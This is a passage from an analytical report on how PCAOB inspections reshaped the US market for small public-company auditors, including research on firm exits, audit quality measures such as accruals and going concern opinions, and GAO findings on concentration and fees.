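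Companies were more likely to switch auditors after a bad report if they had an independent and expert audit committee, large outside shareholders, or sharper conflicts of interest between managers and owners. This is good evidence for the demand channel, because a general increase in compliance costs would not explain this difference. Abbott and colleagues also found no evidence that clients used a bad report to obtain lower fees or easier treatment on going concern opinions. A bad report seems to have reduced an auditor's number of clients rather than its margin on each.

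In *The audit market effects of disputing a GAAP-deficient PCAOB inspection report*, Abbott, Buslepp and Notbohm (2018) studied 113 GAAP-deficient reports, the most serious kind, covering 100 auditors with a total of 805 clients. Clients whose audit committees had accounting expertise were less likely to dismiss an auditor that had disputed the findings in its published response. At least some clients were therefore reading the reports closely enough to weigh the auditor's response.

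These firms were not all marginal. They had 805 clients in total, or about eight each on average, which in the example is just one fewer than a careless firm needs.

Daugherty, Dickins and Tervo (2011) studied both dismissals and resignations. Small firms with deficient reports were more likely to lose public clients either way, and more likely to give up their PCAOB registration. Brian Daugherty, of the University of Wisconsin, told Compliance Week that the smallest firms, typically those with a single public client, lost clients at the highest rate. Most companies that changed auditors moved to another small firm with a clean report or no published report yet. Only 12% went from one firm with a deficient report to another, and a handful chose a larger firm.

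That 12% looks low. CFO reported that 44% of the small firms inspected from 2007 to 2010 had at least one significant deficiency, and the share in the earliest reports was higher. If half of the small firms available to a client had no report yet, and half of the rest had a bad one, a client choosing at random would have picked a firm with a bad report 25% of the time. This comparison is rough because the true mix is uncertain, but it suggests that clients were avoiding firms with bad reports.

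Resignations and lost registrations are harder to assign to a channel. If inspectors report that a firm's audits are deficient, the firm has reason to raise its estimate of p and may decide that staying is not worth the expense. But a one-client firm also has little reason to stay registered after its client dismisses it, and in that case the client made the decision.

### Why clients of the smallest firms react most

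Inspection reports do not name clients, but when a report finds a deficient audit at a firm with only one client, that client knows the audit was its own. At a firm with 27 clients, where inspectors reviewed six audits and criticised two, each client can assume that the deficient audits were of other companies.

Swanquist studied firms for which the PCAOB had inspected every client's audit, so that he could match findings to particular audits. Clients dismissed auditors with deficiencies nearly twice as often as auditors without them. In a larger sample, he found some evidence that findings hurt the smallest firms disproportionately, and no sign that clients reacted less in later years than in the first round of inspections.

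These studies suggest that clients react when a finding is serious or clearly concerns their own audit, and largely ignore other findings. This also explains why their results differ from those of Lennox and Pittman, who counted weaknesses of every kind at firms of every size.

The demand channel also favours larger firms. A firm with one client exits the market when that client leaves. The careless firm with twelve clients in the example can lose three and still cover its costs. A careful firm with five clients cannot cover its costs if it loses even one, so a single unlucky finding could force it to stop auditing public companies.

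Clients also learn less from a bad report when bad reports are common. In the PCAOB's *Staff Update 2024 Inspection Activities*, the deficiency rate at triennially inspected firms outside the global audit networks was 61% for 2024, down from 67% the year before. A client that wants to leave such a firm for another small auditor with a clean record now has fewer to choose from.

### A firm that withdrew, and where its clients went

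DKM Certified Public Accountants, in Clearwater, Florida, had four partners and about six to eight staff. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2015) found that the firm was not independent of three public companies it audited in 2012 and 2013. One partner had been chief financial officer of two of these companies until a few weeks before he joined DKM, and he still owned about 6% of one of them when it filed the accounts DKM had audited. DKM settled without admitting or denying the findings.

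PCAOB inspectors questioned whether DKM's partners had enough time, given their workload, to supervise staff and review working papers with due care.

DKM still had plenty of clients. In the last quarter of 2014 it lost ten small public companies, according to Audit Analytics' quarterly roundup. It had declined to stand again as auditor for six companies, all of which then hired Greene & Company. Three others, which shared the same executives, dismissed DKM in October and rehired it in January.

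In the third quarter of 2015, another small firm, Stevenson & Company, gained 12 small public companies. Most came from DKM, which had by then withdrawn its PCAOB registration, according to Audit Analytics. That December, the SEC (2015) suspended DKM from auditing public companies for at least two years. DKM and the others in the case paid more than $100,000 in total. The SEC's order still described DKM as registered, so the withdrawal may not yet have been final.

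DKM had more than the nine clients that a careless firm needs in the example, and it kept auditing public companies for about two years after the conduct that the SEC punished. The threat of a sanction may eventually have driven it out, but only after its risk of getting caught had probably gone from ordinary to nearly certain.

Six of DKM's clients moved together to one firm after DKM declined to continue, and at least seven moved to another around the time DKM withdrew. This also fits the supply channel better than the idea that each client was searching for a better auditor, although Audit Analytics could not tell what connection there was between DKM and Greene & Company.

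Another case from Florida shows clients moving from one short-lived auditor to the next. Terry L. Johnson CPA gained 28 public clients in 2014, most of them from two firms whose registrations the PCAOB had revoked, according to the Audit Analytics roundup for the second quarter of 2015. All 28 were penny stock companies. Johnson's firm lost a net 20 clients in that quarter, and its registration ended in July. One of its remaining clients, Baltia Air Lines, had changed auditors seven times since 2009 and had hired one of the two revoked firms twice. When clients are willing to hire such auditors, only the regulator can put a weak auditor out of business, because publishing bad inspection reports will not do it.

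## Were the firms that left worse auditors than those that stayed?

DKM and Terry L. Johnson were poor auditors by almost any standard, but they gave up their public clients about ten years after the main wave of exits. The evidence against the 600 or so firms that left in the first years is weaker. On average, they had avoided oversight more often than the firms that stayed, and reviewers and inspectors had found worse faults in their work. But researchers who examined their clients' accounts found no sign that they had audited worse than the small firms that replaced them.

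Most of the argument is in two papers. DeFond and Lennox concluded in 2011 that the firms that left were weak auditors and that PCAOB inspection had improved auditing by giving them a reason to leave. Fargher and colleagues tried to confirm this in a 2018 paper and could not.

### DeFond and Lennox's tests

DeFond and Lennox used records from reviewers and regulators to compare small firms that stopped auditing SEC clients with small firms that continued. They then followed the exiting firms' clients to their next auditors. The data run from 2001 to 2008.

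| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part in AICPA peer review | Exiting and staying firms | Exiting firms avoided it more |
| Obeying PCAOB rules | Exiting and staying firms | Exiting firms failed to comply more |
| Severity of peer review reports | Exiting and staying firms | Exiting firms had worse reports |
| Severity of PCAOB inspection reports | Exiting and staying firms | Exiting firms had worse reports |
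| Going concern opinions | Exiting firms and their successors | Successors were likelier to give them |

All five results point the same way, but some of them can describe only a small part of the exiting group.

About 4% of the peer reviews in Hilary and Lennox's sample ended in a modified or adverse opinion. At that rate, roughly 49 of the 1,200 firms in the scheme would have had one. Even if all of them had left, they would make up only about 8% of the 607 exits. So most exiting firms had either no peer review or one that was clean or reported only milder weaknesses.

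The milder weaknesses are only a limited guide to a firm's quality. Lennox and Pittman tabulated peer review reports up to the end of 2007. Reviewers gave a modified opinion in 7 of the 440 reports with one weakness, 12 of the 267 with two, and 14 of the 144 with three. A firm with three weaknesses could easily receive the same grade as a firm with one.

Inspection reports cover even fewer of the exits, because at least four in five of the firms that left by the end of 2004 had probably never been inspected. The comparison of inspection reports therefore mostly covers firms that registered, were inspected and then left. A firm that quit in 2003 may have been worse than these if it left because it knew what inspectors would find, or better if it left because auditing two public clients was not worth the paperwork.

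Averages of inspection findings also depend heavily on a few bad cases. In Lennox and Pittman's 545 reports, which include some on large firms, inspectors listed 731 weaknesses, or 1.3 per report. The 29 reports with five or more weaknesses contained 39% of them. A few very bad auditors could therefore give the exiting firms a much worse average than the staying firms, even if the typical firm in each group had one weakness or none.

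DeFond and Lennox's finding that the exiting firms had worse inspection reports may understate the difference in audit quality. Because compliance has fixed costs, the exiting firms probably had fewer clients than the firms that stayed. If so, inspectors read fewer of their audits and had fewer chances to find fault.

### Does avoiding oversight make a firm a bad auditor?

DeFond and Lennox count avoiding peer review as a sign of low quality, though a firm could lawfully avoid it by staying out of the AICPA. The partners might just as well have disliked paperwork or thought peer review was a waste of money, as did many auditors who went through it.

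*From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016), a review of 47 studies of audit oversight, includes several that tested whether firms that accepted peer review did better work. Deis and Giroux studied small firms that audited Texas school districts, where a state agency checked the audits independently, and found that peer-reviewed firms did better audits. Rollins and Bremser found that peer-reviewed firms were less likely to face SEC sanctions, and Krishnan and Schauer found that these firms' clients followed disclosure rules more closely in their accounts. But O'Keefe and his co-authors found no significant relationship between taking part in peer review and violations. On balance, avoiding peer review was probably a weak sign of worse auditing.

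Lennox and Pittman found that, once PCAOB inspections began, firms with modified or adverse peer review opinions, or with many weaknesses, were the most likely to drop out of the AICPA's peer review scheme. This supports the idea that firms avoid reviewers who have found fault with them before. Lillywhite and colleagues cite the result as evidence that badly reviewed firms were less likely to register with the PCAOB, but Lennox and Pittman measured departures from peer review, not from public company auditing.

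Failure to comply with PCAOB rules is harder to interpret because a firm's plans to leave affect whether it complies. Suppose a partner decides in early 2003 to give up his one public client after the next audit. He has little reason to schedule a peer review or work through the PCAOB's requirements. He then looks like a bad auditor who left, even though he neglected the rules because he was already leaving. A researcher can reduce this problem by using only behaviour from well before a firm left, but the firm may have planned its exit long in advance.

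Researchers also have an older disagreement about whether following rules makes an audit better. Payne and Ramsay found in an experiment that auditors who documented their work in detail reviewed the evidence more extensively, which should help them catch errors. In Piercey's experiment with 138 auditors from two large firms and 76 accounting students, requiring participants to document their risk assessments tended to make their judgements more lenient. Audit partners in a study by Dowling and co-authors thought that coercive enforcement led firms to rely too much on checklists and to put compliance ahead of quality. A firm that satisfies a regulator will therefore not necessarily be good at finding a false invoice, although a firm that neglects to register is unlikely to be especially careful in its other work.

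### What a bad report measures

Peer reviewers and inspectors judge how a firm did its work, and usually do not establish whether the client's accounts were wrong.

The 2007 study of 316 early inspection reports on small firms found some deficiency at about 190 of them. According to Lennox and Pittman's summary of the study, 80% of the defects in audit work came from insufficient testing of the figures in the accounts, 5% from tests of the client's controls and 15% from the audit opinion. Only 22 reports, roughly one in nine of those with deficiencies, disclosed that the inspection had led a client to restate its accounts. In the other deficient audits, the auditor might have missed an error, or might have signed correct accounts without doing enough to know that they were correct.

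*A review of archival auditing research* (DeFond and Zhang, 2014) defines higher audit quality as greater assurance of high-quality reporting. Under this definition, an auditor that provides little assurance is a bad one, even if its client's accounts are perfect.

Firms could also prepare for peer reviews, so a clean report is weaker evidence of good auditing than a bad report is of poor auditing. Löhlein describes a survey by Russell and Armitage in which almost half of the audit firms admitted working on the chosen files before handing them to the reviewer. A fifth had been able to choose which audit was reviewed, and most of those picked one that was unlikely to draw criticism.

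Inspectors' findings do seem to reflect real differences in audit quality. According to Löhlein's summary of Gunny and Zhang's *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, small firms with seriously deficient reports had clients with worse accruals and more restatements, but they were no less likely to give going concern opinions. Investors also appear to respond to the reports. *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* found that when companies issued new shares, those whose small auditor had a deficient report had to sell at a larger discount to the market price.

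Any comparison of reports also assumes that inspectors are equally strict with every firm. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) suggests that the PCAOB may now be under pressure to go easy on the largest firms. For small firms in the early years, any bias was probably toward harshness. The PCAOB inspected firms with bad peer reviews first, and experiments found that peer reviewers judged an auditor's work more harshly when they knew of a bad outcome or an allegation against the auditor. If inspectors have the same bias, a firm with a bad peer review would tend to get a bad inspection report partly because of the earlier review. DeFond and Lennox's two severity tests would then be less independent of each other than they appear.

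### Fargher, Jiang and Yu look at the accounts

Fargher and colleagues studied the same wave of exits, but judged the auditors by the accounts they had approved. They compared the exiting firms with the small firms that took over their clients and stayed in the market, using the clients' discretionary accruals and the likelihood that clients would restate their accounts. They did not find that the exiting firms were worse on either measure.

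In most of their tests, DeFond and Lennox compared exiting firms with all the small firms that stayed, whereas Fargher and colleagues compared them only with the firms that picked up their clients. These successors may have been worse auditors than the average firm that stayed. They were expanding, as the deficient firms in the 2007 study of inspection reports tended to be. If they had taken on more work than they could handle, the exiting firms could have been as good as their successors and still worse than the typical firm that stayed.

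Fargher and colleagues' comparison is more useful to the clients and their shareholders, though, because a company whose auditor quits can only hire an auditor willing to take it, and that auditor may not be typical.

### How researchers estimate discretionary accruals

The usual method goes back to a 1991 paper by Jennifer Jones. Researchers take many companies in the same industry and year and estimate how accruals normally depend on a company's activity:

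Accruals ÷ A = a × (1 ÷ A) + b × (change in sales ÷ A) + c × (fixed assets ÷ A) + e

A is the company's total assets at the start of the year. Growing sales usually raise accruals, because customers who bought on credit have not paid yet. Fixed assets such as buildings and machines lower them, because depreciation reduces profit without using cash. The coefficients a, b and c come from a regression on the whole group of companies. The remainder, e, is the company's discretionary accruals. A common variant subtracts the growth in unpaid customer bills from the growth in sales, since managers can inflate credit sales.

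Suppose a company starts the year with assets of $10 million, of which $4 million are fixed assets. Its sales grow by $2 million. It reports a profit of $600,000, but its operations brought in only $300,000 of cash, so its accruals are $300,000, or 3% of assets. Suppose the regression gives a = $20,000, b = 0.10 and c = −0.03. The model then predicts accruals of

0.2% + (0.10 × 20%) − (0.03 × 40%) = 1.0% of assets, or $100,000.

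The other $200,000, or 2% of assets, is discretionary. It makes up a third of the reported profit, which looks suspicious.

But the $200,000 might have an innocent explanation. The company may have won a large order in December from a customer who pays in March, which the regression doesn't account for. Such a model predicts accruals badly for tiny companies with one product or one big customer, and these companies made up much of the small audit firms' business. Accruals also depend on both the company's managers and its auditor, so a good auditor with an aggressive client may end up with the same figure as a poor auditor with an honest one. DeFond and Zhang describe this as a general difficulty in the field, where audit quality is "inextricably intertwined" with the quality of the client's own reporting.

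### Is the null result precise or weak?

Fargher and colleagues did not find a difference between the two groups. This would be strong evidence that the groups were equally good only if the tests could have detected a difference large enough to matter, which is doubtful with such small clients and noisy measures.

Suppose a researcher has 600 clients of exiting firms and 600 of successor firms, and that discretionary accruals have a standard deviation of 20% of assets. (These figures are invented, but they reflect that the 607 exiting firms had few clients each and that the accounts of very small companies vary a lot.) The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about ±2.3% of assets. If exiting firms let their clients overstate profit by 2% of assets more than successor firms did, which is as much as the whole discretionary amount in the example above, the test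 would miss the difference about six times in ten.

Restatements are no easier to use for this comparison, because they are infrequent. If successors' clients restated 10% of the time and exiting firms' clients 12%, a test with 600 clients on each side would miss the difference four times in five. If the exiting firms' rate were 15%, the test would detect the difference about three times in four. A null result on restatements is therefore fairly good evidence that exiting firms were not dramatically worse, but it is little help in determining whether they were somewhat worse, which is all that DeFond and Lennox's argument requires.

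Restatements also reveal only the errors that somebody found, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. Suppose 15% of the accounts that exiting firms approved were wrong, compared with 10% at successor firms, but somebody discovers 40% of the errors at the exiting firms and 60% at the successors. Both groups would then have a restatement rate of 6%, even though the exiting firms were worse auditors. Such a difference in discovery rates is plausible because inspectors found some of the errors that led to restatements, and they were much more likely to visit a firm that stayed than one that had already left. However, a new auditor may also find its predecessor's mistakes, which would raise the exiting firms' restatement rate.

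Fargher and colleagues' null result therefore weakens the case that the exiting firms were bad auditors but doesn't refute it. The case now depends more on DeFond and Lennox's test of going concern opinions, their only test that also follows the clients.

### More warnings, or better ones?

DeFond and Lennox found that clients of exiting firms were more likely to get a going concern opinion from their successor auditor. Going concern opinions have an advantage over accruals as a measure, because the auditor alone decides whether to give the warning. Researchers usually assume that an auditor who warns more is better at standing up to clients, but Löhlein points out that it may instead be better at recognising a company in trouble. Either way, the successor would be the better auditor. But a successor that was only more afraid of the regulator would also warn more, without being any better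 at telling which companies would fail.

To separate these, one would count what happened to the companies afterward. A company that fails without a warning is a missed failure, and a company that gets a warning and survives the year is a false alarm. Here is an invented example with 1,000 companies in financial difficulty, 100 of which fail within a year:

| | Exiting auditors | Successors with better judgement | Successors with only more caution |
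|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 200 | 260 | 260 |
| Failures with a warning | 60 | 90 | 66 |
| Missed failures | 40 | 10 | 34 |
| False alarms | 140 | 170 | 194 |

Both kinds of successor give 30% more warnings than the exiting auditors, so comparing how often auditors warn would not distinguish them. Half of the 60 extra warnings are right in the middle column, but only one in ten is right in the last column, compared with 30% of the exiting auditors' warnings.

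An auditor who merely lowers his threshold for issuing warnings adds companies he considers less likely to fail than those he would already have warned about, so the extra warnings should be right less often than the original ones. If a successor's extra warnings are right more often than the exiting auditor's warnings, the successor must have known or noticed something that the exiting auditor did not.

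Even this count would have some error. A going concern opinion can help cause a company to fail by frightening lenders and suppliers, which makes an unwarranted opinion look correct. The successor also judges the company a year or more after the exiting firm did, when more bad news may have emerged.

Caution is a plausible explanation because scrutiny alone seems to change how often auditors issue going concern opinions. Gramling and co-authors studied small firms inspected from 2004 to 2006 and found that those with deficient reports gave more of these opinions to distressed clients after the inspection than before it, so the increase did not come from a change of auditor. Löhlein treats this as an improvement in the firms' behaviour, and it may be, but a partner who has just had a bad report also has a motive to protect himself from criticism. Gunny and Zhang found no link between inspection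 results and going concern opinions, which also makes the opinions look less reliable as a measure of audit quality.

Some of the exits counted were mergers. Lillywhite and colleagues report that Christensen and Smith found clients became less likely to get a going concern opinion when their small audit firm merged with another or joined a larger one. Whether a client's next auditor was stricter therefore probably depended on how its old one had left.

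### Do the clients explain the difference?

Companies that change auditors differ from those that don't, and that difference could explain a rise in going concern opinions even if audit quality stayed the same.

Some companies switch auditors to escape a bad opinion, a practice called opinion shopping. Research publicised by the American Accounting Association estimated that 57% of the companies in its sample did this. Among the shoppers, 16% received a going concern opinion, compared with 28% of the others. If the exiting firms' clients had shopped for opinions in the same way, they should have received fewer warnings. DeFond and Lennox found that they received more, so opinion shopping can't explain the result. If anything, it means that the successors were stricter than the raw figures suggest.

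But opinion shopping could help explain why Fargher and colleagues found no difference in accruals. Managers sometimes change auditors to find one who will accept more optimistic estimates. Accruals would then look worse under the new auditor for reasons that have little to do with how good the old one was, which could hide a real difference in quality between the firms.

The more serious objection to the going concern test is that the clients' finances may have been getting worse. *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year‐end audit fieldwork* compared companies that changed auditors in the middle of the annual audit with companies that changed at other times. The mid-audit switchers were riskier and more likely both to get a going concern opinion and to restate in the new auditor's first year. A small firm thinking of leaving the market in 2003 had good reason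 to leave sooner if one of its clients was close to collapse. The new auditor would then be more likely to issue a going concern opinion because the client was failing, and the old auditor might have issued one too had it stayed.

Exits offer a cleaner test than ordinary changes of auditor because the client did not choose when to switch. That advantage disappears if the firm left because its only client had moved to a rival. To allow for differences between clients, a researcher would compare the clients of exiting firms with companies of similar size and financial health that kept their auditors in the same years, or that changed auditors when no firms were leaving the market.

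### Was inspection the cause?

Weak firms tend to leave any market sooner than strong ones, so finding that the exiting firms were worse auditors would not show that inspection drove them out. To show that the PCAOB made a difference, one would want to know whether the gap in quality between leavers and stayers widened after the Act. The eight earlier exits that Read and colleagues found are too few for a good comparison. If, say, 60% of the leavers had weak reviews in both periods, the reforms would have sped up exit, removing more weak auditors and more good ones, without making it more selective.

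Also, no similar US firms kept auditing public companies under the old system. DeFond and Lennox compare firms that left with firms that stayed. Both groups faced the same reforms, so the comparison can show which firms reacted most, but not what would have happened without the PCAOB.

The PCAOB began inspecting different firms at different times, but it sensibly started with firms that had bad peer reviews, so the firms it inspected early were worse to begin with. If it had chosen the order at random and announced it in 2003, researchers could have used the firms due later as a control group and checked whether firms due for inspection in 2004 left sooner than firms due in 2006.

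Liability insurance is the rival explanation closest to the PCAOB explanation, because insurers also have reason to avoid careless auditors. Using a liability insurer's data, Casterella and co-authors found that the number of weaknesses in a firm's peer review was associated with malpractice claims, and that firms with unfavourable reviews overworked their staff and took on risky clients. If insurers could see these problems, they would have raised premiums most for the weakest firms or refused to cover them. The firms with the worst peer reviews would then have left in 2003 even if Congress had never created the PCAOB, and DeFond and Lennox's comparison of reviews would have produced much the same result.

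DeFond and Lennox found that the firms that left were disproportionately those that had avoided peer review or failed to follow the PCAOB's rules, as one would expect if firms were leaving to escape inspection. Rising insurance premiums and the cost of the Act's other reforms would push out small firms whether or not they minded having a regulator look at their work. Avoidance and rule-breaking are doubtful signs of audit quality, but they are better evidence of why firms left. The finding fits what partners told Read and colleagues about stricter oversight, and it is probably the strongest reason to think that inspection caused a good part of the exits. It would be stronger if all the avoidance had happened before the firms decided to leave.

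The evidence that ties the exits to inspection is mainly about firms' willingness to be regulated, and DeFond and Lennox disagree with Fargher and colleagues on the tests closest to actual audit quality. *SOX after Ten Years*, which surveys research on the whole Act, concludes that financial reporting seems to have improved after 2002 but that research on what caused the improvement is weak.

A later accruals study, *Audit quality following the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's operation*, found that the gap in quality between the four largest firms and the rest narrowed after the PCAOB began work. The departure of the worst small firms could explain this, but if Fargher and colleagues are right that the exiting firms' accruals were no worse than their successors', better work at the firms that stayed is the more likely cause. Lamoreaux found evidence abroad that inspection can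 improve auditors' work. Auditors in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections gave more going concern opinions and reported more control weaknesses than auditors in countries that barred them.

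## Did the exits concentrate the market or leave small companies short of auditors?

Most public companies still had enough auditors to choose from after the exits. A shortage would have weakened the case for inspection. Several hundred small firms left between 2002 and 2006, but the market for auditing the smallest public companies became much less concentrated because the four largest firms dropped small clients and smaller auditors took them on. National figures can't rule out shortages in particular cities. Small companies also ended up paying far more for their audits, though probably not because their auditors lacked competitors.

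### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopolist has the whole market, so the index is 100² = 10,000. If n firms have equal shares, the index is 10,000 ÷ n.

The same exits can be trivial for one client and serious for another. If 600 equal-sized firms audit small companies across the country and half of them leave, the index among them rises from about 17 to 33, which is still close to zero. But if three of the firms that left were among only five equal-sized firms in one city, the index there rises from 2,000 to 5,000.

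GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008), a study for Congress, measured audit market concentration after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act against the antitrust authorities' thresholds. A market is unconcentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is below 1,000 and highly concentrated if it is above 1,800.

Whether to measure the audit market nationally or locally depends on the client's audit fee. A company that pays $3 million can hire a firm from anywhere in the country, but one that pays $30,000 may need an auditor within driving distance because flights and hotels for the audit staff would use up much of the fee.

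The index also treats auditors as interchangeable. A company that loses the only nearby auditor who understands its industry may be much worse off even if several others remain. Gerakos and Syverson (2013), in *Competition in the Audit Market*, avoided this assumption by estimating public companies' demand for each of the four largest firms separately, then calculating how clients would fare if one of the four left.

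### Andersen's collapse and the small exits

Auditing became more concentrated in 2002, but small firms contributed little to this. In July 2003 GAO attributed the concentration to mergers among the largest firms in the 1980s and 1990s and to the collapse of Arthur Andersen. In 2003 the remaining Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audited more than 78% of US public companies, and these clients made 99% of public company sales.

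Small firms collected too little in audit fees for their exits to change national concentration much. In 2002 the Big Four collected 96% of all audit fees, and all other firms shared the remaining 4%. If the small firms that left had held 1% of all fees and each of the Big Four had held 24%, moving all the departing firms' clients to the Big Four in equal shares would have raised the concentration index from about 2,304 to 2,352.

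GAO simulated a much bigger shock, the loss of the smallest Big Four firm, by assuming that its clients would move to other auditors in the same proportions as Andersen's had. In the simulation, the index rose from 2,300 to roughly 3,000.

Only 3% of the small and midsize companies that left a smaller auditor between 2003 and mid-2007 hired a Big Four firm. The exits of small audit firms therefore probably had almost no effect on the overall concentration index.

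Andersen's collapse affected small companies more indirectly. It left the other large firms short of staff just as the Act gave them more work. Officials at those firms told GAO that the firms had resigned from some small audits and raised the fees on others beyond what the clients would pay. CFO reported that each of the Big Four lost more public clients than it gained in 2003. About 21% of the clients that left them went to smaller national firms such as Grant Thornton and BDO Seidman, and another 34% went to regional or local firms. Small auditors who quit that year did so when plenty of new work was available.

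### What GAO found in 2008

By 2006 the market had split according to the size of the client:

| Client's yearly revenue | Big Four's share of companies, 2002 | Big Four's share of companies, 2006 | Index, 2002 | Index, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 44% | 22% | 1,400 | About 800 |
| $100 million to $500 million | 90% | 71% | Above 1,800 | 1,000 to 1,800 |
| Over $1 billion | About 98% | 98% | Above 1,800 | Above 1,800 |

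GAO calculated the index from audit fees. For the smallest companies, an index of 1,400 is equivalent to about seven firms with equal shares of the fees, and 800 to twelve or thirteen.

The number of auditors was falling at the same time. GAO found 434 US firms that were registered with the PCAOB and audited at least one public company in 2006. That is about half of Koltin's figure of 850 for October 2003, and well below the rough 690 for May 2004. Part of the gap exists because GAO left out funds, trusts, subsidiaries and companies with no operations, and so did not count firms that audited only those. Even so, the net decline was probably larger than it appears from the 2004 registration figures.

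Concentration could fall while firms were disappearing because the index depends heavily on the biggest shares. A firm whose share drops from 20% to 10% takes 300 points off the index, while the departure of 300 small firms in the national example added only 17 points. The falling index therefore reflects the Big Four's retreat from small clients and is a poor measure of how many auditors were available to a particular company.

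### Could small companies still find an auditor?

GAO surveyed a random sample of 595 companies, and 73% replied. "Large" here means the Fortune 1000, and "small" means companies whose shares were worth less than $75 million in total.

| Answer | Large companies | Small companies |
|---|---|---|
| Three or fewer firms to choose from | About 80% | 34% |
| Too few choices | 57% | Less than 20% |
| Enough competition | About 40% | About 70% |

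More than 40% of small companies said they had at least six choices of auditor, and 74% would consider one of the smaller audit firms. Small companies also changed auditors often, with 264 changes a year per thousand companies, compared with 28 among large ones. Auditors' departures must have forced some of these changes, but the companies did find new auditors.

The survey's margin of error, up to 12 percentage points on most answers, is too small to reverse the contrast between large and small companies. Timing is a more serious problem, because GAO did its work between October 2006 and January 2008, about three years after the main wave of exits. It could have missed a shortage in late 2003 that had eased by then. It would also have missed any company that had stopped being public because it couldn't find or afford an auditor. There were about 2,800 small companies, so "less than a fifth"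 could still mean that several hundred had too few choices.

The companies most at risk were probably the tiny, cash-poor ones that Scott Sachs's firm in Los Angeles had decided to drop. They were now competing for an auditor's time with former Big Four clients, most of which could pay more. A small audit firm with few staff had good reason to take the better-paying client. Average figures for all companies below $75 million would hide any difficulty the tiniest ones had in finding an auditor.

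GAO also divided the country into six regions and found the audit market highly concentrated in all of them. But the regions are much larger than a city, and the Big Four's fees dominate any index for a whole region. So neither the regional nor the national figures can show whether any city lost most of its auditors, as in the example of the city that falls from five firms to two.

Companies that moved from the Big Four to small auditors were not necessarily worse off. *Market Reaction to Auditor Switching from Big 4 to Third-Tier Small Accounting Firms* examined share prices after such moves between 2002 and 2006. Investors reacted relatively more favourably in the later part of the period, after the introduction of PCAOB inspections, internal control audits and faster disclosure of auditor changes. In the study's interpretation, companies were seeking better service rather than lower fees.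 Inspection may have improved small auditors' reputations, but the three reforms came so close together that its effect is hard to separate from that of the other two.

### Why audits became more expensive

Audit fees rose for companies of every size, most steeply for small ones. Between 2000 and 2006, the median fee as a share of assets rose by 334% for companies with less than $100 million in revenue, 239% for those between $100 million and $1 billion, and 190% for those above $1 billion. The median fee in the smallest group reached about $111,000.

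If concentration had been the main cause, fees should have risen least where concentration fell. They rose most there.

GAO also ran a regression on data from more than 12,000 companies to test whether audit fees were higher in industries dominated by a few auditors, allowing for the client's size and other influences on fees. In general, they were not. The largest companies were a slight exception, paying about half a percent more if the concentration index for their industry was 10% above average.

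Companies that had an internal control audit under Section 404 paid roughly 45% more than those that did not. But many of the smallest companies did not yet need one, so something else must have raised their fees. Midsize and smaller audit firms told GAO that four things had increased their costs the most:

- complicated accounting and auditing standards;
- additional requirements in new standards;
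- preparing for PCAOB inspections;
- hiring and training staff.

Inspection therefore probably raised small companies' audit fees more by adding to their auditors' costs than by reducing the number of auditors. Some of these costs are fixed, so they are hardest to cover for auditors whose clients all pay small fees.

GAO's regression has the same limitation as its regional figures. It measures concentration by industry, so it can't show what happened to fees in a place where most of the local auditors had quit. GAO warned that its data did not establish that fees were competitive, overall or for any one company.

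### Could the remaining small firms expand?

In a GAO survey, 79% of the smaller firms expected to audit more public companies within five years. GAO surveyed all of the 434 firms except the Big Four, which it interviewed, and reported the answers of those with at least five public clients. Staffing was the main obstacle to growth. Of the firms that concentrated on small and midsize companies, 65% said the expense of hiring and training staff seriously held back their growth, while only 27% said the same about meeting several states' licensing rules. Partners also had to fund any expansion with their own money or loans, since an accounting partnership can't sell shares to the public.

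These answers leave out firms with one to four public clients, which had the strongest reasons to quit. The growth plans of a firm with twenty public clients are weak evidence of whether a firm with one will renew its insurance and keep auditing public companies.

Nearly three-quarters of midsize and smaller audit firms had no interest in adding large companies as clients. Some feared that a lawsuit over one large client could destroy the firm. Many had also found easier work selling consulting services that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred companies from buying from their own auditors.

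Most of the others would have been too small, since a single large audit can take hundreds of people. The average smaller firm in a sample GAO used had 46 partners, 332 other professionals and 20 public clients. KPMG, the smallest of the Big Four, had 1,664 partners, 14,038 other professionals and 1,210 public clients. Even the four midsize national firms combined had about 2,600 fewer professional staff than KPMG. So the largest companies would have had no more auditors to choose from even if all the small firms that left after 2002 had stayed.

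Inspection might have helped good small firms grow by giving them a public record to show to clients. Among large companies that would not consider a midsize or smaller firm, 65% gave reputation or name recognition as an important reason. But many of the people GAO interviewed said the published PCAOB reports contained too little information for them to judge a firm.

GAO considered several proposals for reducing concentration, including breaking up the largest firms, requiring companies to change auditors periodically, capping auditors' liability and setting up a shared office of experts for smaller firms to consult. It concluded that each had serious drawbacks and that concentration was not doing enough harm to justify any of them, and it made no recommendations. This conclusion mostly concerns large companies, because they were the ones with few auditors to choose from.

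### The market since then

*The Landscape of Auditing in U.S. Capital Markets*, a PCAOB working paper by Thomas Bourveau and his co-authors, traces these trends from 2003 to 2023. The Big Four's share of total audit fees barely changed, but they came to audit a much smaller proportion of companies listed on Nasdaq or traded over the counter, outside the main exchanges. The retreat that GAO had seen by 2006 was therefore more than a temporary response to Andersen's collapse.

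Clients of the largest firms also became less likely to change auditors, while clients of smaller firms kept changing at a high rate. Bourveau and his co-authors see a growing difference between companies that stay with their auditor for years and companies that keep parting with small auditors, sometimes because the auditor has closed or lost its registration.

The PCAOB's register is a poor guide to whether the exits concentrated the market or left small companies short of auditors. It grew after 2009, when auditors of broker-dealers also had to register. Most of the firms that have left the register did little public company work, so their departure need not have reduced the supply of auditors. These withdrawals don't show what happened in 2002 and 2003, because firms that gave up their public clients before the October 2003 deadline never had to register.

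By early 2026 the Big Four's position depended almost entirely on the kind of company, according to figures from the research company Ideagen:

| Type of company | Big Four's share of companies |
|---|---|
| Large accelerated filers, with at least $700 million of publicly held stock | About 90% |
| All companies except SPACs | 51% |
| Smaller reporting companies | 21% |
| SPACs | 0% |

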